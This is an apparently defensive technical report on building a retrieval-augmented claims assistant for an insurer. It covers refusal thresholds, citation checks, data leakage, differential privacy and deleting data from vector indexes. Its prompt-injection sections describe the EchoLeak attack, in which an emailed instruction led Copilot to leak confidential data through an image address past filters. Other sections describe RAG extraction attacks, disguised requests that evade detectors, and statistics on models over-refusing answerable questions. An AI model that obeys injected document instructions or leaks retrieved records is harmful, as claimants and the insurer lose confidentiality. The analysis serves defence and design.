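Simply preferring newer documents is a poor substitute. In Ahmed and colleagues' tests, ranking by recency as well as relevance reduced this kind of error by 4.6 to 10 points when the dates were accurate. But the insurer has to settle old claims under old rules. The test data in *TimelyRAG* (2026) includes such exceptions, in policies that let some people follow an earlier version. *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) reports that *VersionRAG* (2025), a system that tracks how document versions relate, answered 90% of questions about changing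 documents correctly, compared with 58% for ordinary RAG.

### Where to set the refusal threshold

A separate detector can judge whether the search has found an answer and, if not, withhold the passages. Chandradevan and colleagues replaced the withheld passages with a message that the search had found no reliable results. With a perfect detector, this raised refusals on unanswerable questions from 24% to 84% on average for Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-32B and Claude Haiku 4.5, and cut wrong answers from 65% to 11%. Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 mostly ignored the message. Keeping the passages and adding a warning hardly helped any model the researchers tried it on.

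Detectors miss some unanswerable questions and flag some answerable ones, so the insurer has to balance wrong answers against needless refusals. Suppose handlers ask 1,000 questions, 100 of which the corpus cannot answer. A needless refusal costs €5, because the handler has to look up the answer. The table uses the detection rates that Chandradevan and colleagues measured on Natural Questions. It assumes that the model obeys every refusal, that it gets the remaining unanswerable questions wrong, and that the relevance model wrongly refuses exactly the share its setting allows.

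| Detector | Unanswerable questions caught | Wrong answers | Needless refusals | Cost if a wrong answer costs €30 | Cost if it costs €100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 100 | 0 | €3,000 | €10,000 |
| Relevance model, 5% false refusals | 26% | 74 | 45 | €2,445 | €7,625 |
| Relevance model, 10% false refusals | 46% | 54 | 90 | €2,070 | €5,850 |
| Language model as judge, 28% false refusals | 61% | 39 | 252 | €2,430 | €5,160 |

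At €30, the relevance model with the looser limit is cheapest. Above €54, the judge is cheaper despite its 252 needless refusals. The insurer could reasonably use a stricter setting when the assistant drafts a letter to a customer than when a handler is looking something up.

The same reasoning works for a single question. Let $p$ be the chance that an answer would be wrong, $W$ the cost of a wrong answer and $R$ the cost of a needless refusal. Answering costs $pW$ on average and declining costs $(1-p)R$, so the assistant should decline when

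$$p>\frac{R}{R+W}$$

With $R$ at €5 and $W$ at €100, that means declining when the chance of error is above about 5%. Estimating $p$ is the hard part, and the model's own confidence is a bad guide. *RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) found that models gave more than 73% of their responses with maximum confidence, although only 40% to 69% were right. The insurer should instead use test questions with known answers to measure how often answers are wrong at different relevance scores.

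A system's refusal rate on unanswerable questions means little without its refusal rate on answerable ones. In Muhamed and colleagues' tests with one document per question, GPT-4o failed to refuse only 4.3% of the questions it should have refused, but it refused more than 60% of those it could have answered. Training a model to abstain has a similar side effect. Thakur and colleagues found that a small model trained this way correctly abstained 89% of the time, up from 36% for the original model, but attempted only 44% of the answerable questions.

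Searching more does not reliably solve the problem either. In the same tests, the models correctly abstained 17% of the time without retrieval, 56% with one search, and 46% when they could ask for up to two more rounds. The extra rounds raised accuracy on answerable questions by less than one point. More passages seem to give a model more material that looks like an answer. The second search recommended for frozen pipes therefore needs a limit.

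Testers also have to decide how to score mixed replies. *MARO* (2026) discusses "partial abstention", in which a model declines and then answers anyway. If the assistant writes, "The manual does not give the excess, but the excess is usually €250," a busy handler may copy that figure, so the insurer should count the reply as an answer.

### Checking whether a citation supports the answer

When the assistant does answer, a grounding check tests whether the retrieved passages support what it wrote. Software, usually another language model, splits the answer into claims and checks each one against a matching passage. Suppose a draft says, "The excess is €500, and we will pay the rest within ten days", and cites a page of the 2026 manual. If the page gives the excess but no payment deadline, the ten-day claim is unsupported, even though the citation is real and the page is relevant.

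Miao and colleagues measured faithfulness as the share of claims supported by the retrieved passages. Claude Sonnet 4 scored highest on items with irrelevant text, at 76.8%, so almost a quarter of its claims had no support.

*EvidenT* (Kabra, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a system, built at the financial data company Bloomberg, that checks the evidence before the model writes the answer. The team first ran an ordinary RAG assistant for a month with 55 employees, who asked about 4,000 questions. Some of its citations linked to pages that did not exist. Others linked to real documents that did not contain the cited text, or to documents so long that users struggled to find it.

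EvidenT works in four steps:

1. A language model copies relevant passages word for word from the retrieved documents and records each one's source.
2. Software compares every run of five consecutive words in a copied passage with the source document. If more than 70% of the runs match, it keeps the passage. If only some match, it cuts the passage down to the matching part.
3. If nothing matches, the software looks for the passage in the other retrieved documents. It corrects the source if it finds a good match and drops the passage if it doesn't.
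4. A second call to the language model writes the answer from the remaining passages only, with a citation after each sentence.

The researchers compared this with two kinds of prompt on about 500 questions from the trial. The results are for Llama models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters.

| Method | Answers citing a document that experts had chosen | Answers with a citation to a document the search had not retrieved |
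|---|---|---|
| Ask for citations | 52% / 73% | 31% / 18% |
| Ask for a citation after every sentence | 47% / 71% | 54% / 23% |
| EvidenT | 77% / 93% | 0% / 0% |

The models invented more citations when they were required to give more, particularly the small model. Step 3 was also necessary, because the small model gave the wrong source for 24% of the passages it copied and the large model for 13.5%. EvidenT took about 12 seconds per question instead of 10.

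Kabra and colleagues call the middle column "groundedness", but it only shows whether an answer cited at least one suitable document. An answer with one good citation and four unsupported sentences would count as grounded. The matching step can also miss a wrong amount. Changing one word in the middle of a 30-word passage breaks 5 of its 26 five-word runs and leaves 81% intact, so a passage that says €250 instead of €500 would pass. The insurer should require amounts and dates to match exactly.

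Word matching also cannot establish whether an answer preserves the source's meaning. For example, "Water damage is covered" may be an exact quotation from a sentence that goes on to exclude pipes over thirty years old. EvidenT suits answers that stay close to the source text and was not designed for those that paraphrase heavily or combine several sources. Checking each statement in the finished answer would still be useful for a letter that applies a policy clause to the facts of an insurance claim.

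A citation can pass all these checks and still come from a document that is no longer in force. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026) tested whether a second language model, acting as a judge, would detect this. They gave the judges the titles, dates and summaries of 48 replaced internet standards and the newer standards that replaced them. With a correct record of replacements, the judges caught nearly every outdated citation, but a simple lookup in the record would have done the same. The researchers then deleted half the entries, so that the record listed 24 replaced standards as still in force.

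| Judge | Outdated citations caught from the texts alone | Caught with the incomplete record added |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 of 24 | 1 of 24 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 of 24 | 9 of 24 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 of 24 | 9 of 24 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 of 24 | 0 of 24 |

The judges evidently relied more on the record than on the documents. The insurer can avoid this by keeping the two checks separate. Software looks up the cited edition in the manifest of approved manuals, and the judge receives only the texts. The judge might then catch editions that someone forgot to mark as replaced, but it would also raise some false alarms when a newer document only amends an older one.

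### Why refusals and citations also help with compliance

The GDPR's accuracy principle also covers what the model writes about a claimant, so if the assistant cannot find a diagnosis in the claim file, it should decline to give one rather than guess. It must also say that it found no medical report, so that the handler can check the file. Saying that no report exists may be untrue, and would be a serious mistake in reply to a claimant who has asked for a copy of their data.

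Logged refusals are also useful evidence. If the assistant declines 40 questions about solar panels in a month, the policy team knows what to add to the manual, and the insurer can show a regulator how it finds and fixes gaps.

*From Documents to Decisions* (Wang, Cheng and Chang, 2026) argues that companies can hardly use an answer in a formal decision if they cannot trace it to its sources. A citation to the exact clause and edition shows the insurer's auditors which of the logged passages to check first. It also makes human oversight more realistic, because a handler can check one highlighted sentence in a few seconds but is unlikely to read a 200-page manual before approving a letter.

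## Keeping confidential content from leaking through answers

Highlighting the source sentence lets the handler check an answer quickly, but it also shows the source's exact words. That is fine for the policy manual, but not for a medical report whose contents the contractor must not learn.

Suppose the report states that Ms Keller has had a herniated disc since March 2024. An answer to the contractor could leak this report in four ways:

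| Kind of leak | What the contractor might read |
|---|---|
| Copied wording | "Ms Keller has had a herniated disc since March 2024" |
| Personal identifiers | Her date of birth and phone number, from the top of the report |
| Facts in other words | "The claimant has long-standing back trouble, so meet her on the ground floor" |
| Confirmation that the record exists | "You are not allowed to see Ms Keller's medical report" |

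A control can stop one form of leakage and miss the others. For example, deleting phone numbers does not keep the back trouble from leaking. *SoK* (Bodea, Meisenbacher and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 72 papers on privacy in RAG and found that few of those dealing with leakage specify which form they protect against.

Attackers also differ in how much data they want. Xu and colleagues distinguish between extracting a record chosen in advance and recovering as much as possible of an unknown corpus through repeated questions. A daily limit on questions slows down a contractor who needs hundreds of them to copy the claims database, but not a former partner who needs only a few to learn Ms Keller's diagnosis.

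### Finding out whether a record is in the corpus

Membership inference can do harm even if the attacker learns only that a document is in the corpus. For example, if the corpus contains a letter from a psychiatric clinic about a customer, that customer was probably a patient there.

Arzanipour, Behnia and colleagues (2025), in *RAG Security and Privacy*, define the test as a guessing game:

1. A referee flips a fair coin. On heads, the referee picks a document from the corpus, and on tails, one from outside it.
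2. The attacker asks the system a question and receives the answer, together with the chosen document.
3. The attacker guesses whether the document is in the corpus.

If $b$ is the result of the coin flip and $\hat b$ is the guess, the system protects membership when

$$\left|\Pr[\hat b=b]-\tfrac12\right|\le\delta$$

for a negligibly small $\delta$. In other words, the answer must leave the attacker no better off than someone guessing at random. Real attackers have an advantage that this game leaves out, because they usually have the document first and can write their questions to fit it.

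Checking permissions before the search meets this standard for documents the attacker may not read, apart from side channels, because those documents do not influence the answer. The reply also has to be the same whether a document is forbidden or does not exist. "I found no report that you can open" is safe, unlike the refusal in the table. However, the check does not protect documents that the assistant may use to answer but must not disclose.

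### Why models follow instructions in documents

Indirect prompt injection lets someone who has never used the assistant cause a leak, as the repair shop did with its white text. It is one of the most common techniques in the AI vulnerability reports that Microsoft (2025) receives. The injected text can be in an email, a shared document, a web page or even a plain text file.

Ordinary database software can receive commands and data separately. If a customer enters a command in the name field, a well-written program stores it as a name instead of running it. Microsoft's *Safeguarding AI against jailbreaks and other prompt attacks* explains that a language model receives the system prompt, the question and the passages as one stream of text. Developers have trained the model to follow instructions, and nothing in that stream reliably separates the user's instructions from a stranger's.

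Deleting every sentence that looks like an instruction would not work either, because the policy manual contains many legitimate instructions, such as "ask the claimant for the police report".

### EchoLeak

The best-documented case in an enterprise product is EchoLeak, a vulnerability that Aim Labs researchers discovered in Microsoft 365 Copilot, which answers questions using a company's emails and files. *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), a record by Spain's cybersecurity institute INCIBE, gives a publication date of 11 June 2025 and a severity of 9.3 out of 10.

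According to the case study *EchoLeak* (2025), an outsider could send an employee an email containing instructions for Copilot. If Copilot retrieved that email while answering a question, it could put confidential data into the web address of an image. The employee's program would then load the image automatically, sending the data out without the employee clicking on anything.

The attack got past a classifier meant to detect injected instructions and a filter meant to remove outside links from answers. It also got past a list of approved web domains, because a Microsoft service on that list could forward the request.

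Permissions did not prevent the attack, because Copilot used only data that the employee was entitled to read. TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit* quotes the exploit's discoverers, who argue that an email from someone without privileges "should not be able to relate to privileged data". By that principle, the repair shop's invoice should never be in the same prompt as Ms Keller's medical report.

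Microsoft closed the vulnerability on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. According to heise online's *Critical vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot shows risk of AI agents*, the company said that nobody had exploited it. Fixing one attack path does not remove the underlying weakness, however, and a year later Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) described another flaw in the same product that let an unauthorised attacker inject commands and obtain information.

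### Separating instructions from data

Microsoft divides its defences into probabilistic ones, which make an attack less likely to succeed, and deterministic ones, which guarantee that a particular attack fails.

Microsoft's main probabilistic method, Spotlighting, marks outside text so that the model can recognise it. The software can put random markers before and after the text, insert a special character between its words, or convert it into a simple code that the model can read. The system prompt then tells the model not to obey anything in the marked text. A separate classifier, Prompt Shields, checks for known kinds of injection before the model answers. Both are worth having, but the model can still disobey the system prompt, and EchoLeak got past a classifier. Microsoft therefore advises developers to assume that some injections will succeed and to design the system to contain them.

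The insurer can get a firmer guarantee for invoices by reading them separately. One model call receives only the invoice and returns the amount, the date and the claim number. Ordinary software checks that the amount is a number and the date is a date, and passes on only these fields. The invoice can still cause a wrong amount, but instructions in it can no longer make the assistant summarise a medical history, because no sentence from the invoice reaches the prompt that contains the medical report. This also means the assistant cannot use the shop's written description of the damage in that prompt.

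### Closing the ways out

An injected instruction can leak data only if the data has a route to the attacker. Microsoft lists four: images that load automatically, links that the user clicks, tools that send or publish data, and covert channels, in which the attacker learns something from whether the assistant used a tool.

The claims assistant needs very few of these. It can display answers as plain text without images. Software can build each link from a retrieved document's identifier, so the model never writes a web address. If the insurer allows requests to other servers, it should check that none of those servers forwards requests elsewhere. The assistant should have no tool that can send anything while its prompt contains text from outside.

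Microsoft relies on the user's consent for actions that remain risky. For example, Copilot can draft an email in Outlook, but the user has to approve and send it. Neither user approval nor blocking images and links would have stopped the invoice attack, because the handler approved the letter and the letter itself carried the confidential content out.

A fixed template would help more. A payment letter to a repair shop needs an amount, a claim number and a date. If the model can fill in only those three fields, it can't include a diagnosis. Letters that need free text should go through a filter as well as a handler.

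### Removing identifiers and rewriting passages

These measures do little against an authorised user who asks for too much. To guard against that, the insurer has to change what the model receives or what it may release.

Software can replace names, addresses and phone numbers with codes before indexing, but handlers search by name and claim number. Bodea and colleagues point out that if the search needs personal information, the protection has to come after retrieval. Replacing every name also removes clues that connect passages. *Protection Is Not One Event* cites a 2026 study in which anonymisation reduced recall by up to 35%. The study's more selective method still had leakage rates of 0.17 on medical conversations and 0.33 on questions about the Enron emails. Even without a name, a report may identify someone through details such as an unusual job and the date of an accident.

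Another approach is to drop passages that are not similar enough to the question, so that vague requests for "everything" return little. The survey cites a 2024 result in which such a threshold reduced copying but lowered answer quality from 0.39 to 0.13 on ROUGE-L. This metric scores how closely an answer's wording follows a reference answer, from 0 to 1.

A newer test in the same survey found a smaller but still large loss. With a minimum similarity of 0.5, a score for whether answers contained the right phrase fell by 9 to 13 points across four models. A more common score, based on all the words in the answer, hardly fell and in one case rose by 3.6 points, because most models wrote shorter answers and the score penalises length. A tester who looked only at that score would have concluded that the threshold did not make answers worse. The threshold is also weak protection against a precise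 question. A question about Ms Keller's back is very similar to her report, so the report would pass the threshold.

Software can also rewrite or summarise passages before the answering model receives them. For the contractor, the insurer can go further and store the one fact the contractor needs, "claim file complete", as a separate passage with its own permission, so the medical report never has to enter the contractor's prompt. This works for facts the insurer can foresee, but not for open questions.

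### What an output filter missed

An output filter checks the finished answer. The simplest kind looks for patterns such as phone numbers and bank details, while others look for wording copied from protected documents. Peiyang Liu and colleagues tested the second kind in *Protection Is Not One Event*.

The experiment used 192 documents, half from Wikipedia and half scientific papers. People wrote three questions about facts in each document, and the attacker had no access to these questions. The search returned three documents for each request. After standardizing the formatting, the filter removed every run of eight tokens that also occurred in a protected document. The attacker was a program that could send three queries, adapting each one to the text, refusals and deletions in earlier responses.

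The results below are for Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on 40 documents that the search found. The percentages in the third column are out of 120 facts, three per document.

| Control | Copied a span of 20 tokens | Hidden facts recovered | Answer traced to its source document |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.5% | 60.0% | 25.0% |
| Filter | 0% | 48.3% | 42.5% |
| Filter and an instruction to summarise | 0% | 39.2% | 40.0% |
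| Filter and permission check | 0% | 22.5% | 20.0% |
| All three | 0% | 27.5% | 30.0% |

The zeros in the second column follow from the filter's rule, which deletes all 13 runs of eight tokens in any 20-token span. The attacker still recovered 58 of the 120 facts, compared with 72 without the filter. With only 40 documents, the 95% intervals for these two results overlap widely (37% to 61% and 46% to 73%), so it is uncertain how much, if at all, the filter protected facts.

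The number of questions mattered far more. With the filter on, the attacker had recovered 3.3% of the facts after one question, 5.0% after two and 48.3% after three, so a test with a single question would have greatly overstated the filter's protection.

The 48.3% figure may not be a reliable estimate of a real system's leakage rate. The rate was 63% for Wikipedia articles and 24% for scientific papers, and the model may have known some of the Wikipedia facts from its training. The policy for some documents allowed answers and forbade only quotation, so not every recovered fact would count as a breach. Human judges of a separate sample of answers found that the filter cut substantial disclosure from 33% to 0% on Qwen3-8B, but only from 67% to 39% on the larger Phi-4-14B. Even so, the experiment undermines any claim that a system keeps its documents confidential because it does not copy them,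 since a paraphrased diagnosis still reveals the diagnosis.

The filter is still useful against copying and has little effect on the quality of ordinary answers. In tests with four other models, it changed 7% to 17% of these answers and lowered their average quality score by at most about 0.01. It has to standardize the formatting before comparing text, because a version that looked for exact matches missed 96% of the copies on Qwen3-8B when the attacker had the model put separators between words.

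Some systems also use a language model to block suspicious questions before the search. The survey describes one that stopped extraction attempts in English but had leakage rates of 7.5% for questions in Arabic and 17.5% in Swahili. An insurer whose customers and staff speak several languages should test its filters in each of them.

### How design choices change leakage

Even components that have nothing to do with security can change how much leaks. In *LeakDojo*, Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026) ran six published attacks on RAG systems with different models, documents and components. The attacker could ask 200 questions to extract as many different passages as possible. The score is the number of passages leaked as a share of the maximum possible with 200 questions.

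Each attack combines a question that brings up new passages with an instruction that makes the model repeat them. Total leakage was close to the product of the two success rates:

$$\text{leakage}\approx\text{share of questions that trigger a leak}\times\text{share of new passages retrieved}$$

In one attack on the Enron emails, Gemini 3 Flash leaked in response to every question, and the questions reached 88.4% of the possible passages. Multiplying the two rates gives 88.4%, close to the measured leakage of 88.3%. Halving either rate would halve the leakage, so restricting the contractor to assigned claims helps even if the model repeats everything it receives.

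Models that are better at following instructions tended to leak more, with a correlation of 0.58. That explains about a third of the differences between models, and the choice of attack matters too. These are the leakage scores for two attacks on the Enron emails:

| Model | Pirates of the RAG | RAG-Thief |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 88.3% | 44.4% |
| GPT-5.1 | 83.2% | 3.3% |
| o4-mini | 73.7% | 28.4% |
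| Qwen3-8B | 70.2% | 64.1% |
| Qwen3-235B | 46.2% | 65.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 6.8% | 64.4% |

DeepSeek-V3 looks by far the safest in one column and is among the worst in the other. An insurer that compares models using only one attack could easily pick the wrong one. It should repeat the comparison whenever it changes models.

Zhang and colleagues also added three common components to the pipeline. A query rewriter, which rephrases the question in several ways to improve the search, made attacks easier because even badly written attack questions reached many passages once rephrased. A re-ranker made no significant difference. A summariser reduced leakage considerably, but the answers became less faithful to the documents.

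More generally, systems with more faithful answers leaked more, because an assistant that sticks to its sources also tends to repeat them to an attacker. The insurer should still want faithful answers, since an assistant that invents policy terms is useless to its handlers. To limit leaks, the insurer should control which passages reach the prompt rather than rely on the model to use them loosely.

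How much the summariser helps also depends on what counts as a leak. LeakDojo counts overlap in wording, which summarising reduces. When Liu and colleagues told Qwen3-8B to summarise in its own words and counted exact facts instead, leakage fell by 0.4 percentage points, which is indistinguishable from zero. LeakDojo's method differs in that its summariser shortens the passages before the answering model receives them. But a useful summary will usually keep the main facts, such as the diagnosis in a medical report.

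A detector that screened questions stopped nearly all of the existing attacks, but Zhang and colleagues then got past it by disguising their requests as harmless tasks. Adding a filter on the answers reduced the leakage but did not stop it.

### Differential privacy

All these controls depend on guessing what an attacker will try. Differential privacy instead limits how much any one record can influence the output, whatever the attacker does. Let $X$ and $X'$ be two corpora that differ in one record, and let $M$ be a system whose answers include some randomness. In the definition that Arzanipour and colleagues use, the system is $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set of possible outputs $S$,

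$$\Pr[M(X)\in S]\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(X')\in S]+\delta$$

A smaller $\varepsilon$ means stronger privacy, and $\delta$ allows a small chance of failure. Suppose $\delta$ is zero and an answer has a 20% probability without Ms Keller's report. With $\varepsilon=0.1$, adding the report can raise that probability to at most 22.1%, so someone who sees the answer learns very little about whether the report was included.

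The method works well for statistics. If a manager asks how many storm claims involved an injury, one claimant can change the count by at most one, so software can add random noise of typical size $1/\varepsilon$, which is 10 for $\varepsilon=0.1$. A count of 340 might come out as 332, which is accurate enough for planning.

But if the manager asks 100 times and averages the answers, most of the noise cancels. Every answer therefore uses part of a privacy budget, and under the simplest rule the answers' $\varepsilon$ values add up. The last column below gives the best success rate the guarantee allows in the membership game, which is $e^{\varepsilon}/(1+e^{\varepsilon})$ when $\delta$ is zero.

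| Questions at $\varepsilon=0.1$ each | Total $\varepsilon$ | $e^{\varepsilon}$ | Best possible rate of correct guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 52.5% |
| 10 | 1 | 2.7 | 73.1% |
| 100 | 10 | 22,026 | 99.995% |

After 100 questions, the guarantee rules out almost nothing. A real attacker may be much less successful than the limit allows, but the mathematics no longer ensures this.

Applying this to written answers is harder. One proposal adds noise to the relevance scores, so that the attacker cannot be sure why a passage was or wasn't selected. That is not enough by itself, because the selected passages still reach the model unaltered, and an answer that quotes Ms Keller's report proves that the report is in the corpus. The writing needs protection as well. *Protection Is Not One Event* describes a method that applies differential privacy to votes on each next word. As in the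 voting defences against poisoned documents, no single passage should decide the result.

The answer to a question about one claim, however, has to come from a single passage. The handler who asks for Ms Keller's diagnosis needs an answer that depends entirely on her report, which differential privacy prevents. Very strict settings can also ruin the text. In one study that the survey cites, the model's ability to predict text broke down when $\varepsilon$ was between 0.01 and 0.05.

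Private-RAG, another system in the survey, makes the budget last longer by keeping a separate one for each document. It answered hundreds of questions with a total $\varepsilon$ of about 10, compared with about 1,000 under simple addition. Once a document has used up its budget, the system permanently removes it from the search, so the insurer would lose access to its most consulted claim files first.

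## Deleting data and keeping audit records

Keeping a document out of the search does not erase it. The right to erasure is one of the data protection rights people exercise most often, according to the EDPB's *2025 Coordinated Enforcement Action Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers* (2026). Suppose the insurer has settled Ms Keller's claim and she asks it to erase the medical report about her back. But the assistant used the report in several answers, and the insurer may have to show later how the assistant arrived at them.

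### Where the copies are

*Faults and Pitfalls in Implementing the Right to be Forgotten* (Sun, Guggenberger and Shastri, 2026) traces what a delete command does in Elasticsearch, a widely used search engine. The table applies the paper's findings to the claims assistant and adds the data copies specific to RAG.

| Copy of the report | What an ordinary delete command does | What removes the copy |
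|---|---|---|
| Source file | Deletes the file, but does not inform the index | A deletion routine that covers every store |
| Passages in the keyword index | Hides them at once; the text stays until the engine next merges its files | A forced merge |
| Embeddings | Usually only marks them as deleted | A rebuild, or destroying an encryption key |
| Cached search results | Nothing | Clearing the whole cache |
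| Transaction log (recent changes, kept in case of a crash) | Nothing until the engine next empties it | Emptying it early |
| Replicas on other servers | The same as on the main server | The same steps |
| Summaries written by a model | Nothing | A record of which documents each summary used |
| Backups | Nothing | Restoring, deleting and saving again, or letting them expire |
| Technical event logs | Nothing | Editing the log files |
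| Logged prompts and answers | Nothing | A separate deletion rule |

Sun and colleagues wrote a script that removes deleted data from all the Elasticsearch copies. On a collection of 36 million documents, most steps took less than a second. Clearing the cache cut the engine's speed to 50–60% of normal for a few seconds. The backup took longest, with about 12 minutes to restore it and another 12 to save it again. At that rate, an insurer with 30 nightly backups would need 12 hours per deletion request, so it makes more sense to let backups expire on a fixed schedule and repeat recent deletions whenever someone restores one. Google promises to remove all copies from its cloud service within 180 days.

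Staff also have to find the copies they must delete. Most deployments keep no record of which passages contain each person's data, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), which discusses the similar duty in India's data protection law.

### Summaries that outlive their source

If the assistant stores a summary of each claim to avoid rereading the file, Ms Keller's summary probably mentions the herniated disc. In *Forget the Lineage*, Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane (2026) measured this problem in AI agents' memories, which contain summaries and facts written by a model. They planted 71 secrets, such as door codes, in ten long conversations, let a model write the memories and then deleted the messages with the secrets. Their attacker had every stored file and the current encryption keys.

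After ordinary deletion, the attacker recovered at least the topic of 70 of the 71 secrets. Encrypting each message with its own key and then destroying that key reduced this only to 67, because the summaries were encrypted with separate keys.

The researchers' system, Linera, derives the key of each summary from the keys of everything the model read while writing it:

$$k_{\text{summary}}=\text{HKDF}(k_1\,\|\,k_2\,\|\cdots\|\,k_m\,\|\,r)$$

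HKDF is a standard function for making keys, $k_1$ to $k_m$ are the sources' keys, and $r$ is a secret value for this summary. Once the insurer destroys the means of computing $k_1$, nobody can decrypt the summary, even in an old backup, and staff do not have to find the summary first. The attacker recovered nothing, but a variant that counted only the three most similar texts as sources still leaked the topic of 13 secrets.

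The drawback is that a summary is deleted even if the erased text was merely among its sources. If the insurer erases a random share $p$ of its documents, a summary based on $f$ of them survives with probability $(1-p)^f$. With 100 sources and 1% erased, that probability is 37%. In the experiment, erasing 1% of messages destroyed 73% of the memories when the model wrote them from whole sessions and earlier summaries, but only 3.8% when it wrote them from four messages at a time. Rewriting the lost memories from the surviving messages restored answer quality.

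The insurer can limit the damage by summarising each claim separately. This does not help if the clinic's invoice also mentions the herniated disc, because the invoice is a different source.

### Why vector indexes keep deleted entries

In an HNSW index, each entry stores links to its neighbours but no list of the entries that link to it. To remove Ms Keller's embedding, the software has to find the entries that link to it, either by searching the graph or by keeping a second list that doubles the link data (Wu, Jin and colleagues, 2026, *MERIT*). It also has to reconnect the neighbours, because searches for other passages may pass through the deleted entry.

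Most systems therefore mark the entry as deleted and filter it out of the results. This is fast, but searches do more unnecessary work as deleted entries accumulate. Some systems store new entries in separate segments and remove deleted entries when they merge the segments, so every search has to combine results from several segments. Others rebuild the index periodically, which takes extra computing and causes occasional slowdowns.

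MERIT removes entries in place. It finds some of the affected neighbours with a limited search, reconnects them, and raises the deleted entry's version number so that any remaining links to it are ignored. A deletion takes about as long as an insertion and is 3 to 19 times faster than with earlier methods. MERIT is designed for fast and accurate search, so an insurer would still have to check that the old embedding is gone from the disk.

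### Recovering text from deleted embeddings

In *Ghost Vectors*, Chakraborttii, García Alvarado and colleagues (2026) tested what deleted data someone with access to the index files, such as a dishonest administrator or a thief with a backup, can recover. They stored 5,000 Wikipedia texts in each of three systems and deleted 500. ChromaDB no longer returned the deleted texts, but the researchers read all 500 embeddings from its index file. The HNSW index they used in FAISS has no delete function. They could not read Weaviate's files, but inferred that the embeddings were still there because the database grew after the deletion.

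Vec2Text is a program that turns embeddings back into approximate text. It recovered 25.5% of the names and 46.4% of the places from the embeddings of 98 biographies of living people.

Recovery rates were higher on 1,000 invented medical records, at 73.4% for gender, 49.9% for surnames and 28.0% for diagnoses, but the baseline for this test is weak. In the control, the researchers encrypted the embeddings and threw away the key, and they report 0% recovery for every field, even gender, which anyone can guess correctly about half the time. For surnames, they also fed Vec2Text random noise, which never produced a correct match. A fairer control would be the best guess someone could make without the embedding. Compared with a coin flip, the gain for gender is about 23 points instead of 73.

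Vec2Text recovered almost nothing from real intensive-care notes until researchers retrained it on medical text. It then scored about as well on the notes as it had on Wikipedia. It is therefore uncertain how much of Ms Keller's report a thief could read. However, it is well established that the embedding survives an ordinary deletion, at least in ChromaDB and FAISS.

The proposed remedy is epoch key rotation. When a customer asks for deletion, the system encrypts that customer's embeddings and destroys the key. This took 2.5 milliseconds for 500 embeddings, and Vec2Text recovered nothing afterwards. However, the researchers warn that deleting the key from an ordinary SQLite database can leave it in unused parts of the file, so they recommend keeping keys in separate hardware.

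Chakraborttii and colleagues rate fully rebuilding the index as no better than marking entries as deleted, because an attacker may have copied the old index. But they concede that embeddings copied before a key rotation also remain readable, so the same objection applies to rotation. Old backups become unreadable only if the insurer encrypted the embeddings from the start and kept the key out of the backups.

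### Whether a deleted entry still shapes searches

Searches still pass through entries marked as deleted, so these entries can affect the results. Chakraborttii and colleagues compared an index with marked entries to one without them, and 95% of the result lists differed. Some of these differences may come from rebuilding the index, since two graphs built from the same data can also give different results.

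In *Ghost Echoes*, Mukkuzhi, Uwayisenga and colleagues (2026) looked for lasting effects of deleted records using only ordinary queries. They stored 500 invented patient records, found a query that ranked a chosen record first, deleted that record and repeated the query. The deleted record never reappeared in the results. But the average embedding of the top five results moved by a median of 0.1522, compared with 0.0412 when they deleted a similar record from outside the top five. They interpret the difference as a lasting influence of the deleted record.

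Most of it is probably ordinary replacement. When the top result disappears, another record moves into the top five, so the average has to move even if the system forgets perfectly. Replacing one of five embeddings moves the average by a fifth of the distance between the old one and the new one. A shift of 0.1522 therefore corresponds to a distance of

$$5\times0.1522\approx0.76$$

For embeddings of length 1, this means a cosine similarity of about 0.71, which is not unusual for two similar patient records. The control avoids this effect because it deletes a record that was not in the top five.

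Mukkuzhi and colleagues also rebuilt the index without the deleted record and measured the same 0.1522. The rebuilt index never contained the record, so this result suggests that their measure picks up something other than the record's remaining influence. They conclude instead that rebuilding does not help.

Judging by the 0.0412, deletions seem to disturb the graph, because under an exact search, deleting a record outside the top five would not change the top five. This is a reason to check search quality after many deletions, but the disturbance does not disclose anyone's diagnosis.

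### Rebuilding, rotating keys or partitioning

The insurer can also split the index into partitions, such as one per claim, and rebuild or delete only the affected partition. The times in the table come from the test in which Chakraborttii and colleagues deleted 500 embeddings.

| Method | Cost | What it proves | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuild the index | 2.25 seconds; grows with the whole index | The current index does not contain the embedding, which an auditor can check | Older copies and backups |
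| Rotate keys | 2.5 milliseconds; the search found 90.4% of the right top ten while encrypted entries stayed in the graph | The insurer signed a statement that it rotated the key at a certain time | Readable copies made earlier; a surviving copy of the key; summaries with other keys |
| Partition the index | Work on one partition only, but broad searches have to combine many | The partition is gone, or no longer contains the embedding | Older copies and backups |

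The signed statement is useful for an audit, but a signature cannot show that no copy of the key exists.

Partitioning and encryption work well together. In the agent tests, Linera stores embeddings in groups of at most 64, and each group's key depends on the keys of all its members. To delete one embedding, Linera decrypts the group, destroys that embedding's key and saves the rest under a new group key. Older copies of the group are then unreadable. Claim files suit this approach because most questions concern one claim and most erasure requests concern one person.

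### What an audit record must contain

Suppose a repair shop disputes a letter that the assistant drafted in March. To reconstruct the draft in November, an investigator needs the following:

| Record | What it establishes |
|---|---|
| User, role and time | Who asked, and in what capacity |
| Permissions at that time | Whether the user was allowed to read each passage |
| Question, search settings and index version | Why the search returned these passages |
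| Identifier and version of each passage | Which text the answer relied on, and who had approved it |
| Complete prompt, including the system prompt | What the model actually received |
| Model version and settings | Which model wrote the answer |
| Output, and what the handler did with it | What the assistant wrote, and what the insurer sent |

Rerunning the question is a poor substitute. By November, the handler may have changed jobs, the supplier may have withdrawn the model, and even the same model may word its answer differently.

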